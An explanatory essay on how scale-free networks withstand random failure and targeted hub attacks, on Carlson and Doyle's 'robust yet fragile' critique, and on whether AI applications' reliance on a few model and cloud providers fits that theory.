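# Scale-free networks, hub attacks and AI's dependence on a few providers

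## What did Albert, Jeong and Barabási find about random failure and attack?

In a scale-free network, most elements have few connections and a small number have very many. In 2000 Albert, Jeong and Barabási, physicists at the University of Notre Dame, reported in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* that such networks hold together when elements fail at random but break apart when someone deliberately removes the best-connected ones. Their examples were the Internet and the World Wide Web. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry, because many AI applications depend on a few models, and those models run in the data centres of a few cloud companies.

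A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which other people build applications. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that few developers train frontier models, because only well-resourced ones can afford to. Here, a provider is a company that supplies either a foundation model or the cloud computing on which models and applications run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the underlying infrastructure as even more concentrated.

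*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats AI agents that share a few models as a highly non-uniform network, with the models as its "critical nodes". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that damage to a few nodes can have outsized effects on connected systems. Whether AI's dependencies have the same shape as the networks Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied is a separate question.

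### Two networks with equal numbers of links

A network consists of nodes joined in pairs by links, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. Albert and colleagues generated two networks on a computer, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Since every link has two ends, the mean degree in both is 4. The networks differ in how evenly the links are distributed among the nodes.

One network is a random graph of the kind that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied, in which each pair in a fixed set of nodes has the same small probability of being linked. The nodes' degrees, or numbers of links, follow a Poisson distribution, so most are close to the mean and large ones are extremely rare. With a mean of 4, the best-connected of 10,000 nodes will typically have 13 or 14 links.

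The other network is scale-free. The share of its nodes with degree k falls as a power of k, here as 1/k³, so doubling the degree divides the share by eight. The Poisson tail falls far more steeply. By the paper's formula, about 25 of the 10,000 nodes should have 40 links or more, and the largest should have about 200. A node with far more links than most is called a hub.

Barabási and Albert had proposed the method for producing hubs a year earlier, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). It combines growth with preferential attachment. The network grows from a few nodes by adding one at each step, and each new node brings a fixed number of links (two, if the mean degree is to be 4). Under preferential attachment, the chance that a new link goes to a given node is proportional to the number of links that node already has, so a node with twenty links is ten times as likely to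 get the next one as a node with two.

Early arrivals therefore end up with more links. In the model a node's degree grows as the square root of time, so in a network of 10,000 nodes the hundredth arrival ends up with about 20 links and the 2,500th with about 4. Barabási and Albert called this a "rich-gets-richer" phenomenon. They also tested growth and preference separately. Growth alone produced an exponential tail and almost no hubs. When they kept preference but fixed the number of nodes, a power law appeared at first, but links accumulated until every node was connected to every other. The preference also has to be strictly proportional to degree, because other forms lost the power law in their simulations.

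### Removing nodes

In their 2000 paper, Albert and colleagues use "error" for random failure, the removal of nodes chosen at random. A targeted attack removes nodes in order of degree, highest first. They tracked two quantities as they removed nodes. The first was the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes, which they called the diameter, though that word more often means the longest such path. The second was the size of the largest cluster, the largest set of nodes that can all still reach one another. The critical fraction, f_c, is the share of nodes whose removal breaks that cluster into small pieces.

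Deleting 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left its diameter unchanged, but deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. The random graph's diameter rose slowly under both kinds of deletion, with no substantial difference between them at these small fractions.

Under random failure, the scale-free network's largest cluster shrank but did not break apart. With 5% of nodes deleted, only single nodes and pairs had separated from it. At 18%, a cluster of about 8,000 nodes remained, and the other fragments had five nodes or fewer. Even at 45%, a large cluster persisted and no fragment had more than 11 nodes. Under attack, the same network had a definite breaking point at about 18%, where the large cluster disappeared and left fragments of no more than about 100 nodes.

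They then ran the test on maps of two real systems. The Internet map had 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Each node was an autonomous system, which is a network controlled by one operator, such as an Internet service provider. Deleting 2.5% of the nodes at random, several times the 0.33% failure rate they cited for Internet routers, did not change the diameter. Deleting the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it, and the map broke apart when about 3% were deleted this way. A sample of the web, with 325,729 pages and nearly 1.5 million hyperlinks, broke apart when 6.7% of its pages were deleted, starting with those that had the most outgoing links. The Internet map records connections between operators, not between individual machines, and Carlson, Doyle and colleagues later disputed that the Internet depends on hubs of this kind.

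Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, repeated the model experiment with networks half the size and found the same pattern, if anything more strongly. Removing the most connected 2% of nodes nearly doubled the scale-free network's average path length. They also showed why this average is a poor measure of damage once a network breaks into pieces. Two nodes with no route between them are infinitely far apart, so researchers have to measure paths within the largest remaining piece, and a small piece has short paths. When they attacked their scale-free network, the average path rose to 30 links with 10% of the nodes removed, then fell to 4 with 20% removed.

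They instead used efficiency, which averages the inverse of the distance between each pair of nodes, so an unreachable pair counts as zero. Removing the top 2% of nodes halved the scale-free network's efficiency, from 0.24 to 0.12, and removing the top 10% reduced it to nearly zero. Once removals went well past a few per cent, the random graph also did worse under attack than under random failure, a difference that had been too small to see over the narrower range.

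### Why hubs protect against chance

Most nodes in a scale-free network have only a few links, so random failures mostly remove nodes whose loss hardly matters, while the hubs keep the rest connected. Cohen, Erez and colleagues expressed this as a formula the same year in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*. They used percolation theory, the part of statistical physics that studies when scattered connections form a cluster spanning the whole system.

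Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at its end. If the cluster is to continue through that node, the node needs at least one link besides the one just travelled. Well-connected nodes turn up more often this way, because more links lead to them, so the average degree of the node one reaches is higher than the plain mean ⟨k⟩. It is

κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. That leaves κ − 1 onward links on average. If a fraction f of the nodes has vanished at random, each onward link still leads somewhere with probability 1 − f. The cluster is on the point of collapse when (κ − 1)(1 − f) = 1, which gives

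f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

The argument assumes that links are uncorrelated, meaning that a node's degree doesn't affect which nodes it links to, and it neglects loops. Networks grown by preferential attachment don't quite fit these assumptions, so the formula is approximate for them.

For the random graph with mean degree 4, the Poisson distribution gives ⟨k²⟩ = 4² + 4 = 20, so κ = 5 and f_c = 0.75. For the scale-free network with exponent 3, the largest degree K is roughly 2 × √10,000 = 200, where 2 is the smallest degree. In the continuum approximation, κ is then about 2 × ln(200/2), or 9.2, and f_c is about 0.88. κ is larger for the scale-free network because it depends on the squares of the degrees. A single hub with 200 links adds 40,000 to the sum of squared degrees, as much as 10,000 nodes with two links each.

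As such a network grows, its largest hub grows too. If the exponent is at most 3, κ grows without limit and f_c approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the Internet, with an exponent of about 2.5 and over a million nodes, would lose its spanning cluster only after more than 99% of its nodes had failed at random.

A network that survives in this sense can still be badly fragmented, though. Link, LaViolette and colleagues, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, studied finite power-law networks whose smallest nodes have a single link. In one resembling the Internet, after each node was deleted with probability one half, only about 25% of the surviving nodes were still in the giant cluster. The formula gives the point where the last large cluster disappears, but most users would notice problems well before then.

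Attack weakens the protection hubs provide in two ways, which Cohen, Erez and colleagues separated in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*. Removing the top nodes lowers the largest remaining degree and κ, and it also strips links from the nodes that remain. At exponent 3, the share of links lost is the square root of the share of nodes removed, so removing the top 1% of nodes removes 10% of the remaining nodes' links, and removing the top 5% removes about 22%. For a smallest degree of 2, their equations predict collapse when the share of nodes removed reaches roughly 0.2, close to the 0.18 in the simulation. They also found that distances inside the cluster grow sharply near the threshold, which is consistent with the doubled diameter at 5%.

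Eighteen per cent of 10,000 nodes is 1,800 nodes, which is more than a few hubs. Ranked by original degree, the top 1,800 include nodes with about five links, barely above the mean. Callaway, Newman and colleagues made this point with exact solutions in *Network robustness and fragility*. A power-law network with exponent 2.7 looks fragile because removing the top 1% of its nodes destroys the largest cluster, but it also looks robust because that 1% includes every node with more than about ten links. A scale-free network can lose its largest hubs and stay connected, though the paths between nodes get longer.

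### The figure of 0.28

In their 2000 paper, Albert and colleagues reported a critical fraction of 0.28 for the random graph and described it as breaking up in much the same way under random failure and under attack. But the percolation formula gives 0.75 for random failure, and the difference is too large to be explained by rounding or finite-size effects.

*Nature* published a correction, *Erratum*, on 25 January 2001. In a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási presented the same two networks and showed that attack breaks both after removing a much smaller fraction of nodes than random failure does. The scale-free network breaks first under attack. For random graphs, the review gives the critical fraction as f_c = 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, which is 0.75 at mean degree 4.

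Most likely, then, 0.28 is the random graph's threshold under attack. For a Poisson network of mean degree 4, the equations of Callaway and colleagues put that threshold at about 0.36 if nodes are deleted in order of their original degree. Callaway's team notes that Albert's team instead recalculated every degree after each deletion. Holme, Kim and colleagues, in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, found that recalculating often makes an attack more harmful, so one would expect a value somewhat below 0.36. This is still an inference. The 2000 paper also reports a very faint peak in fragment size near 0.75 for the scale-free network under random failure, but the formula would put the threshold at about 0.88.

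If the inference is right, attack lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.28 in the random graph and from about 0.88 to 0.18 in the scale-free network. By these figures, the scale-free network still withstands random failure better than the random graph does, and attack less well. But the random graph is also more vulnerable to attack than to random failure, and the original contrast was so striking in large part because the two had seemed to affect that graph equally.

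Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, reviewed the proofs and ran extensive experiments. They judged the basic results "clearly true and important" but found the differences between failure and attack, and between Poisson and power-law networks, "much less striking than generally thought". The finding that holds up best is probably the early one that removing the most connected few per cent of nodes greatly lengthens paths, while removing the same number at random does not. Crucitti and colleagues reproduced it independently, and it does not depend on the exact point at which the network breaks apart.

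### What the test leaves out

These results concern only topology, the pattern of links, as Albert and Barabási's later review states explicitly. A node counts as connected if any path reaches it, but the tests don't include traffic along the paths. In a working network, losing a hub shifts its traffic onto other nodes, which have limited capacity and may fail in turn, so a topological test can understate the damage. Using the diameter to measure performance also assumes that messages immediately find the shortest surviving route, but real rerouting takes time and may end up on a worse path.

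Repair reduces the damage from an attack, but in the 2000 test a deleted node stays deleted while the attacker moves on to the next. *A repair strategy to the attacked random and scale-free networks* compares the same two kinds of network with repair added to the attack. Once operators can restore a hub, the damage depends on how long it stays down as well as on how many others go down with it. The 2000 test includes the order of the deletions but not how long each outage lasts.

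## What did Carlson and Doyle mean by "robust yet fragile"?

Albert, Jeong and Barabási traced robustness and fragility to the pattern of links in a network. J. M. Carlson, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and John Doyle, who works on control systems at the California Institute of Technology, traced them to design. Engineers have limited resources and use most of them to protect against the disturbances they expect. The resulting system copes well with those disturbances but badly with rare or unforeseen ones. Carlson and Doyle called this highly optimized tolerance, or HOT, and argued that natural selection can produce it too.

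In this usage, a system is always robust to something in particular. A house can be robust to earthquakes and fragile to floods, and money spent on its foundations can't be spent on a flood wall. In their overview *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle argued that specialised internal structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour inevitably go together, and that neither is an accident of evolution or engineering.

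### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle showed the mechanism in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a toy forest, a grid of 32 by 32 squares that are each either empty or hold one tree. A spark lands on one square. If that square holds a tree, the tree burns, along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the share of squares that still hold a tree after the fire, averaged over where the spark might land.

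If trees are placed at random, yield rises with density only up to a point. Once about 59% of the squares hold trees, a single connected cluster spans the grid, and one spark can burn much of the forest. A planner can plant well beyond that density by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle made sparks much more likely in one corner, then added trees one at a time, each on the square that gave the highest expected yield. This simple procedure reached yields above 0.9. The firebreaks enclosed small cells of trees where sparks were common and large cells where they were rare.

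The planned forest has weaknesses that the random one lacks. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next cell. The layout also depends on a forecast of where sparks will land. If it was optimised for one pattern of sparks but they land evenly over the grid, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size, so large fires become more common than small ones. Small changes don't have this effect on a random forest, though it burns more on average. The planner can protect against flaws or a second spark by planting less densely, but this reduces the yield somewhat.

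The design need not be perfect for this to happen. In a second letter with the same main title, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), Carlson and Doyle varied the amount of planning and found that even small amounts produced HOT states.

### Two hazards and one budget

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduced the idea to a budgeting problem. Hazard i occurs with probability p_i, and the designer spends an amount r_i on limiting the damage it does. In the simplest case the loss is inversely proportional to the spending, so doubling the spending halves the loss. (Their formula also subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect the best allocation.) The designer then minimises the expected loss

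Σ p_i/r_i, subject to Σ r_i = 1.

Spending slightly more on hazard i lowers the expected loss at the rate p_i/r_i². At the best allocation, this rate is the same for every hazard, because otherwise the designer could reduce the loss by moving money from one hazard to another. So r_i is proportional to √p_i.

Suppose there are two hazards, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The common one is 99 times as likely but gets only about ten times as much of the budget, 0.91 against 0.09. The loss is about 1.1 when the common hazard strikes and about 11 when the rare one does. Because the larger loss is so unlikely, the expected loss is only 1.2. An even split would give a loss of 2.0 whichever hazard struck.

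Suppose the forecast was wrong and the two hazards are equally likely. The expected loss of the optimised design rises to about 6.0, while that of the even split stays at 2.0. The optimised design does worse than the even split once the rare hazard's true probability passes about 9%.

| Budget for common and rare hazard | Loss from common hazard | Loss from rare hazard | Expected loss if forecast is right | Expected loss if hazards are equally likely |
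|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 and 0.09 (optimal) | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 | 6.03 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.36 | 2.67 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moving part of the way towards an even split, as in the middle row, raises the expected loss by about 13% if the forecast is right, and cuts it by more than half if the hazards turn out to be equally likely. So in this example a designer can avoid most of the extreme fragility by accepting a slightly higher expected loss. But that only works for hazards on the list. A hazard that nobody thought of has a budget of zero, and the formula then puts no limit on the loss, though in a real system the loss can't exceed the size of the system.

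Doyle and Carlson also used the model to explain why the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law. In a two-dimensional forest, doubling the density of firebreaks cuts the burned area to about a quarter, and the model then predicts that the share of fires above a given size halves each time that size quadruples. This agreed well with records of 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land. The evidence that design produced this pattern is weaker, though. Doyle and Carlson acknowledged that nobody had optimised the layout of these forests in this way, and that historical fires without human intervention seem to follow much the same curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the theory must assume at least two power laws to derive one.

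These objections don't undermine the argument about fragility, because the two-hazard example involves no power law of disaster sizes. Carlson and Doyle called power laws the "least consequential" of the four features they listed for HOT systems. The others were high performance under expected conditions, hypersensitivity to flaws and surprises, and specialised structure.

### Four networks with the same degrees

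Doyle then applied the argument to the Internet with different collaborators. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) drew four toy networks of routers, the machines that forward traffic. All four have the same list of degrees, which follows a power law. They differ only in which nodes link to which.

To measure the difference, the team multiplied the degrees of the two nodes at the ends of each link and added up the products:

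s(g) = Σ d_i d_j, over all links (i, j) in the network g.

S(g) is the sum, over all links, of the product of the two linked nodes' degrees, divided by the largest sum that any connected network with the same degrees can reach. It is at most 1, and it is high when hubs link to other hubs. For example, if two nodes have 10 links each and two have 2 links each, a link between the two large nodes and another between the two small ones add 100 + 4 = 104 to the sum. If each large node links to a small one instead, the two links add 20 + 20 = 40, though no node's degree has changed.

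S also measures how likely a network is to arise by chance, given its degrees. Preferential attachment and similar random procedures almost always produce networks with high S. A researcher who studies only networks generated this way will see hubs in the middle nearly every time, and may conclude that a power law causes hubs to be central.

Most of the argument concerns two of the four networks, SFnet and HOTnet. SFnet has S = 1.0, and its hubs are joined together at the centre. HOTnet has S = 0.34. The team modelled it on Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, which connected routers in 11 cities by fast long-distance links. HOTnet's core routers have a few high-capacity links. Its high-degree routers are at the edge, where they gather traffic from many users with slow connections.

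Hardware limits and cost both favour this layout. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve a few fast links or many slow ones. Long links are expensive, so operators have a reason to merge traffic before sending it across the country. When Doyle's team gave both networks the same limits on router capacity and the same model of demand, HOTnet could carry 5.76 × 10^11 bits per second and SFnet only 4.89 × 10^9, a difference of more than a hundredfold. SFnet's central hubs reached capacity while the rest of the network was mostly idle.

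The team then deleted routers from each network, starting with those whose loss would do the most damage, until about 20% were gone, and rerouted the traffic through the remaining capacity. SFnet was fragile when it lost its hubs, as expected from the 2000 paper. HOTnet's most critical routers were low-degree ones in the core, and it withstood their loss well. Even after substantial damage, it carried more traffic than SFnet did intact.

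The critics designed HOTnet themselves and compared it with an extreme case, SFnet, but a third network, RNDnet, had the same weaknesses as SFnet. RNDnet has S = 0.61 and is typical of what preferential attachment produces. The fourth, BADnet, has S = 0.33 and also performed poorly, so a low S doesn't guarantee a good design. Randomly swapping links while keeping every degree the same quickly ruined HOTnet's performance and improved SFnet's very little. Good designs are rare among the possible networks, which is why random models don't produce them.

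A more serious limitation is that the test measures traffic. When a high-degree router at HOTnet's edge fails, the network loses little traffic because that router's users have slow connections, but all of them are cut off. Counting users would have made those routers look more important.

Finding a power law in a list of degrees doesn't show that the hubs are critical, and this main logical point doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, restated the point by describing the inference as a mistaken converse. Preferential attachment produces both a power law and hubs that hold the network together, but many other processes also produce a power law. To tell whether the hubs are critical, one has to know where they sit and what passes through them.

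### Failing off and failing on

If the Internet doesn't depend on hub routers, its fragility must come from something else. Doyle and colleagues distinguished two ways a component can fail. It can "fail off", meaning it stops working and drops out of the network, or "fail on", meaning it keeps working but does harm.

The Internet's designers planned for components to fail by shutting down. Its protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, let the network keep working without any given component. When a router stops responding, neighbouring routers detect this and send traffic another way, whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Doyle's team credited this robustness to protocols and feedback more than to spare equipment. Spare routes are of little use unless the network can detect damage and switch to them.

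The same mechanisms also allow a component to do damage if it keeps running but misbehaves. Routers act on the routes that other routers announce. If one announces a false route, its neighbours may send it their traffic, through the same process that would have steered them around a dead router. Doyle's team listed worms, viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks as familiar examples. The network delivers worms and viruses as efficiently as any other data. The team attributed the real Internet's fragility to the hijacking of its mechanisms and said that it was only indirectly related to the pattern of links.

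Here too, the designers concentrated on the problems they expected. They planned for machines to fail, but did much less to guard against machines being used maliciously while still following the protocols. Carlson and Doyle had already described computer networks as robust to the loss of a router but extremely sensitive to bugs in network software. Alderson and Doyle (2010) later generalised the point in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, arguing that engineered systems become complex mainly to be robust, and that the added complexity can itself create new fragility.

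In their 2000 paper, Albert's group simulated both random failure and targeted attack by deleting nodes, so both are cases of failing off. The attacker chooses targets cleverly but can only switch them off. The tests don't cover an attacker who takes over a hub and keeps it running, even if the map of the network is accurate.

### Operators and routers

The two groups partly studied different graphs. Albert's group used a map of connections between operators, while Doyle's group studied individual routers. Albert and colleagues made this easy to overlook by comparing the share of operators they deleted with a failure rate for routers.

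The strongest engineering argument applies mainly to routers. A single router can't have both very many links and very high capacity on each, but an operator can buy more routers, so a highly connected operator may carry a great deal of traffic without becoming a bottleneck. Doyle's group recognised that connections are less constrained at the higher, more virtual layers of the Internet. They gave the World Wide Web, the other real network in the 2000 paper, as an example of almost complete freedom.

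The 2005 paper makes a strong case that destroying a few well-connected routers would not break up the Internet. It doesn't overturn the finding that the map of operators broke apart when about 3% of its nodes were removed. The practical meaning of that finding is less clear, because deleting one node from the operators' map means that every router belonging to a large company fails at once, which takes something like a fault in software that they all run.

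The more general lesson seems to hold for operators as well. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared three maps of this kind with artificial versions that kept some features and changed others. It simulated attacks in which failures spread from node to node as traffic shifted. The degree distribution alone did not determine how well a network survived, which also depended on whether nodes of similar degree were linked to each other and how densely the best-connected nodes were linked among themselves.

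Alderson and colleagues regard the router question as settled and report that Internet researchers have largely given up scale-free models of the physical network. They also complain that many network scientists still believe it has vulnerable hubs. They are, however, a party to the dispute. The detailed public evidence comes largely from Abilene, because commercial operators don't allow detailed maps of their networks to be published. Doyle and colleagues say their conclusions also held for the commercial and regional networks they checked.

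### How common are scale-free networks?

A separate dispute is whether real networks are scale-free at all. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 network data sets from many fields, using criteria that ranged from strict to loose. Even when they accepted indirect evidence, only 52% of the data sets qualified. Another 43% showed neither direct nor indirect evidence. The evidence was somewhat stronger for some biological and technological networks.

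The replies mostly concern how closely the data must follow a power law. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) summarises the argument of Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed departures from the power law among nodes with few links and found that, by that standard, scale-free networks are definitely not rare. The paper adds that standard statistical tests can wrongly reject a power law when the degrees of linked nodes are correlated. It took smaller samples from each network and tested whether the degree distribution changed with size as theory predicts for a scale-free network of finite size. Many of the networks passed.

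Many maps of real networks are samples, so a strict test for scale-free structure may reject the sample even if the whole network would pass. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) builds on an earlier proof that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free, and proposes a looser definition that covers such parts.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions, and *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* itself notes that different hypotheses can lead to different results. Broido and Clauset's finding counts against the claim that scale-free networks are universal. It is much less informative about whether a given network can withstand the loss of its hubs, because the effect that Albert's group described doesn't require an exact power law.

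In the percolation formula of Cohen and colleagues, a few nodes with very many links are enough to raise κ, whatever the shape of the rest of the degree distribution. Suppose a network has 10,000 nodes, of which 100 have 100 links each and the other 9,900 have two, a distribution nothing like a power law. If the links join nodes at random, κ is about 35, and the network keeps its large cluster until roughly 97% of its nodes have failed at random. Yet deleting the 100 hubs, 1% of the nodes, leaves only short chains. This network is more robust to random failure and more fragile to attack than the scale-free network in the 2000 paper.

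That calculation assumes that links form at random. A designer with the same list of degrees could instead join the 9,900 small nodes in a ring with 100 links missing, then attach one hub at each gap and use the hubs' other links to connect them to each other. The effect of losing the hubs would then depend on where they sit, as it does in HOTnet.

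## Do AI applications depend on hubs of the kind the theory describes?

Most people who worry about AI's reliance on a few companies did not get the worry from network theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this reliance as a problem of "single points of failure". Switching to another model may not help, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. In this passage, the report cites studies of algorithmic monoculture (many institutions making decisions with the same algorithm), types of systemic risk, and similarities between models.

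Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, start from the financial meaning of systemic risk, which is the breakdown of a whole system and not just one bank. They distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the simultaneous failure of several models that share training data or design. If a leading language model gave biased answers, for example, hiring, lending and content moderation could all become biased in the same way. They quote a definition of systemic risk as interdependent failures in a network, but they cite neither Albert nor Barabási. *The AI Resilience Gap* applies the monoculture argument to British finance and adds that a firm can't see how many others rely on the same model, and can't fix the problem with its own controls.

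*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites network science, including a textbook Barabási co-wrote, but for networks in general. One of its footnotes makes a point close to Doyle's, that the power lines whose loss is most likely to bring down a grid may not be the largest or the most heavily loaded. Two 2026 studies of interacting AI agents cite the 2000 paper itself, but they are about conversation and influence, not dependence on a provider.

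### Reaching other nodes and needing a provider

In the 2000 removal test, a node survives if it still belongs to the largest cluster. That is the wrong condition for an AI application. A customer-service chatbot needs a working model and a working cloud to host it, but it does not need to reach other applications.

The two conditions can give very different results on the same network. Mathlib is a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose modules import one another. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), deleting the five most-imported of its 7,563 modules cut only 28 others off from the largest cluster, so the library is almost undamaged by the 2000 test. But a module can't compile if something it imports is missing, so far more than 28 modules would stop working.

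In a simple model, 23 providers serve all applications, each application uses one provider, and none can switch. Three providers serve 40%, 25% and 15% of the applications, and the other twenty serve 1% each. If a randomly chosen provider fails, the average loss is 100/23, or 4.3% of applications. The average would be the same if all 23 providers were equal, because the shares would still add up to 100%.

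| Share of applications lost | Three large providers and twenty small ones | 23 equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one random failure | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Median, one random failure | 1% | 4.3% |
| Worst single failure | 40% | 4.3% |
| Three largest fail together | 80% | 13% |
| Average, if the chance of being hit is proportional to size | 24.7% | 4.3% |

When applications are concentrated on a few providers, 20 of the 23 possible failures each take down only 1% of applications, so a long run of small outages could make the system look safer than it is. An attacker who can disable any one provider can choose the largest and take down 40% of applications, compared with 4.3% if they were spread evenly.

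The last row applies if larger providers are hit more often, for example because attackers prefer them. The average loss is then the sum of the squared shares, 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.247. Squares appear here for the same reason as in Cohen's κ, because larger hubs are hit more often. Economists use this sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), to measure market concentration.

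The equal averages in the first row depend on every provider being equally likely to fail. Large providers may well be more reliable, since they can afford more engineers and spare capacity. If the three large ones failed half as often as the small ones, the expected loss would be 40% lower than if they all failed at the small providers' rate. Concentration could therefore reduce the average loss while making the worst case much worse. The worst case matters separately because simultaneous losses are harder to absorb. A hospital that loses its AI system can send work to another hospital, unless that one has lost the same system.

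This is only partly the pattern that Albert's group found. Hubs in a scale-free network keep other nodes connected, but a large provider does nothing for applications that use its competitors. The only remaining protection against random failure is that most such failures are small. There is also no critical fraction of failed providers at which the system falls apart, since each failure adds only that provider's share to the loss.

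Real applications can be more or less vulnerable than the model suggests. Some can switch to a second provider, so they stop only if both fail. But an application usually needs several things at once, such as a model, a cloud and a network connection, and losing any of them stops it. *Exploring Vulnerability in AI Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) describes how foundation models are made in a similar way. It lists computing power, data, talent, capital and energy as inputs that can only partly replace one another, so a shortage of any one threatens the industry even if the others are plentiful.

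### Market shares

The example's shares are invented, but real markets are also concentrated. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 63% of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Synergy's shares for the following quarter as 28%, 21% and 14%. Those three shares alone make the HHI at least 0.14.

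CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the latest combined share, 67% for the second quarter of 2026. Amazon had lost two percentage points in a year and Google had gained two. The 67% is probably not a rise from 63%, because the two totals seem to cover different markets. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025* put the combined share at 68% in the same quarter for which Synergy's company shares add up to 63%. All these figures also include cloud computing that has nothing to do with AI.

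The evidence on access to models is weaker. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise market for language models reached through an API, which lets one program call another. The three large providers in the example have a smaller share, 80%. But the estimate is a year old, and it leaves out models that companies download and run themselves. It also doesn't measure how many applications would stop if a provider failed, as a share of the total.

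The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes this concentration to the high cost of developing a leading model and to self-reinforcing advantages. A company with many users, for example, can train its next model on the data they generate. This resembles preferential attachment, but it doesn't show that providers' shares follow a power law, which would be hard to test with so few large providers. The example only requires the shares to be unequal.

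### Live use, descent and commercial ties

Maps of the AI industry contain at least three kinds of link, and removing a node means something different for each.

The links in the example represent live use. An application that calls a model, or a model that runs in a cloud, stops if its supplier stops. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists the case of ByteDance, which reaches OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. A failure at either OpenAI or Microsoft can interrupt this kind of access. But OpenAI also offers its models through Google Cloud, so they may still be available elsewhere if one cloud fails.

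Descent links a model to the earlier one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, it started from. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the parent disappears, but the model may have inherited the parent's defects. In Doyle's terms, a parent that "fails off", or stops working, does its descendants little harm, while a flaw that leaves it running can spread to them.

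Software packages are similar, because an installed copy remains in use after its maintainers stop working on it, with its bugs intact. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu and Nie, 2025) mapped 13,486 nodes and 28,704 dependencies among the open-source components used to build and run language models. The five most connected nodes averaged 1,207 dependents each. Critical vulnerabilities reached an average of 142 nodes at the second layer of the dependency tree, and one popular library, *transformers*, could affect more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly.

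Commercial ties include investments, partnerships and acquisitions. For example, Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. If an investor withdraws, the company it funded may eventually be in trouble, but applications don't stop working immediately.

### The map of 4,520 organisations

Cen and colleagues mapped links between AI organisations. They began with 36 providers of foundation models, searched Google month by month from November 2022 for articles about their deals and partnerships, and used a language model to extract the relationships. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links dated up to October 2026.

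Those links include live use, commercial ties, lawsuits and regulation. Some are repeats, because the team counts a relationship again in each month that an article reports it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months. When the team checked a random sample of 50 extracted relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail and four sources were no longer accessible, so the extraction seems fairly accurate. The search's omissions are a bigger concern.

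Google has the highest degree across the main types of relationship, at 1,345, followed by NVIDIA with 1,163, Microsoft with 1,031, OpenAI with 981 and Anthropic with 771. The top 15 are all among the 36 companies the search started from, whether one counts all these relationships or only the supply of goods and services. A search that starts from a company finds many of that company's links, while a cloud or chip company outside the list appears only when an article about someone else mentions it.

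The search can't explain all of the concentration, though. The team found that links between companies concerning models were as concentrated as if about 28 companies held equal shares of them. If the 36 starting companies had held every link in equal shares, the figure would have been 36, so they must differ in how often they appear. The search set the same limit on results for each starting company, but Google entered it twice, as DeepMind and as Google AI, and famous companies attract more articles. The order among the 36 is probably more informative than the gap between them and everyone else. Repeating the search from a list of hospitals or banks would be a good test of whether the same hubs appear.

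Overall, the best-connected tenth of companies hold 80% of the links by this count. The HHI is 0.054 for computing and hardware and 0.036 for models, well below the 0.14 calculated from three cloud companies' revenue, though the markets differ. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. The trend is less clear than they conclude. Two of their measures have trended upward, which they take as evidence of rising concentration. But their third measure, the number of equal companies that would give the same HHI, has also risen, which by their own definition means links are spread more evenly.

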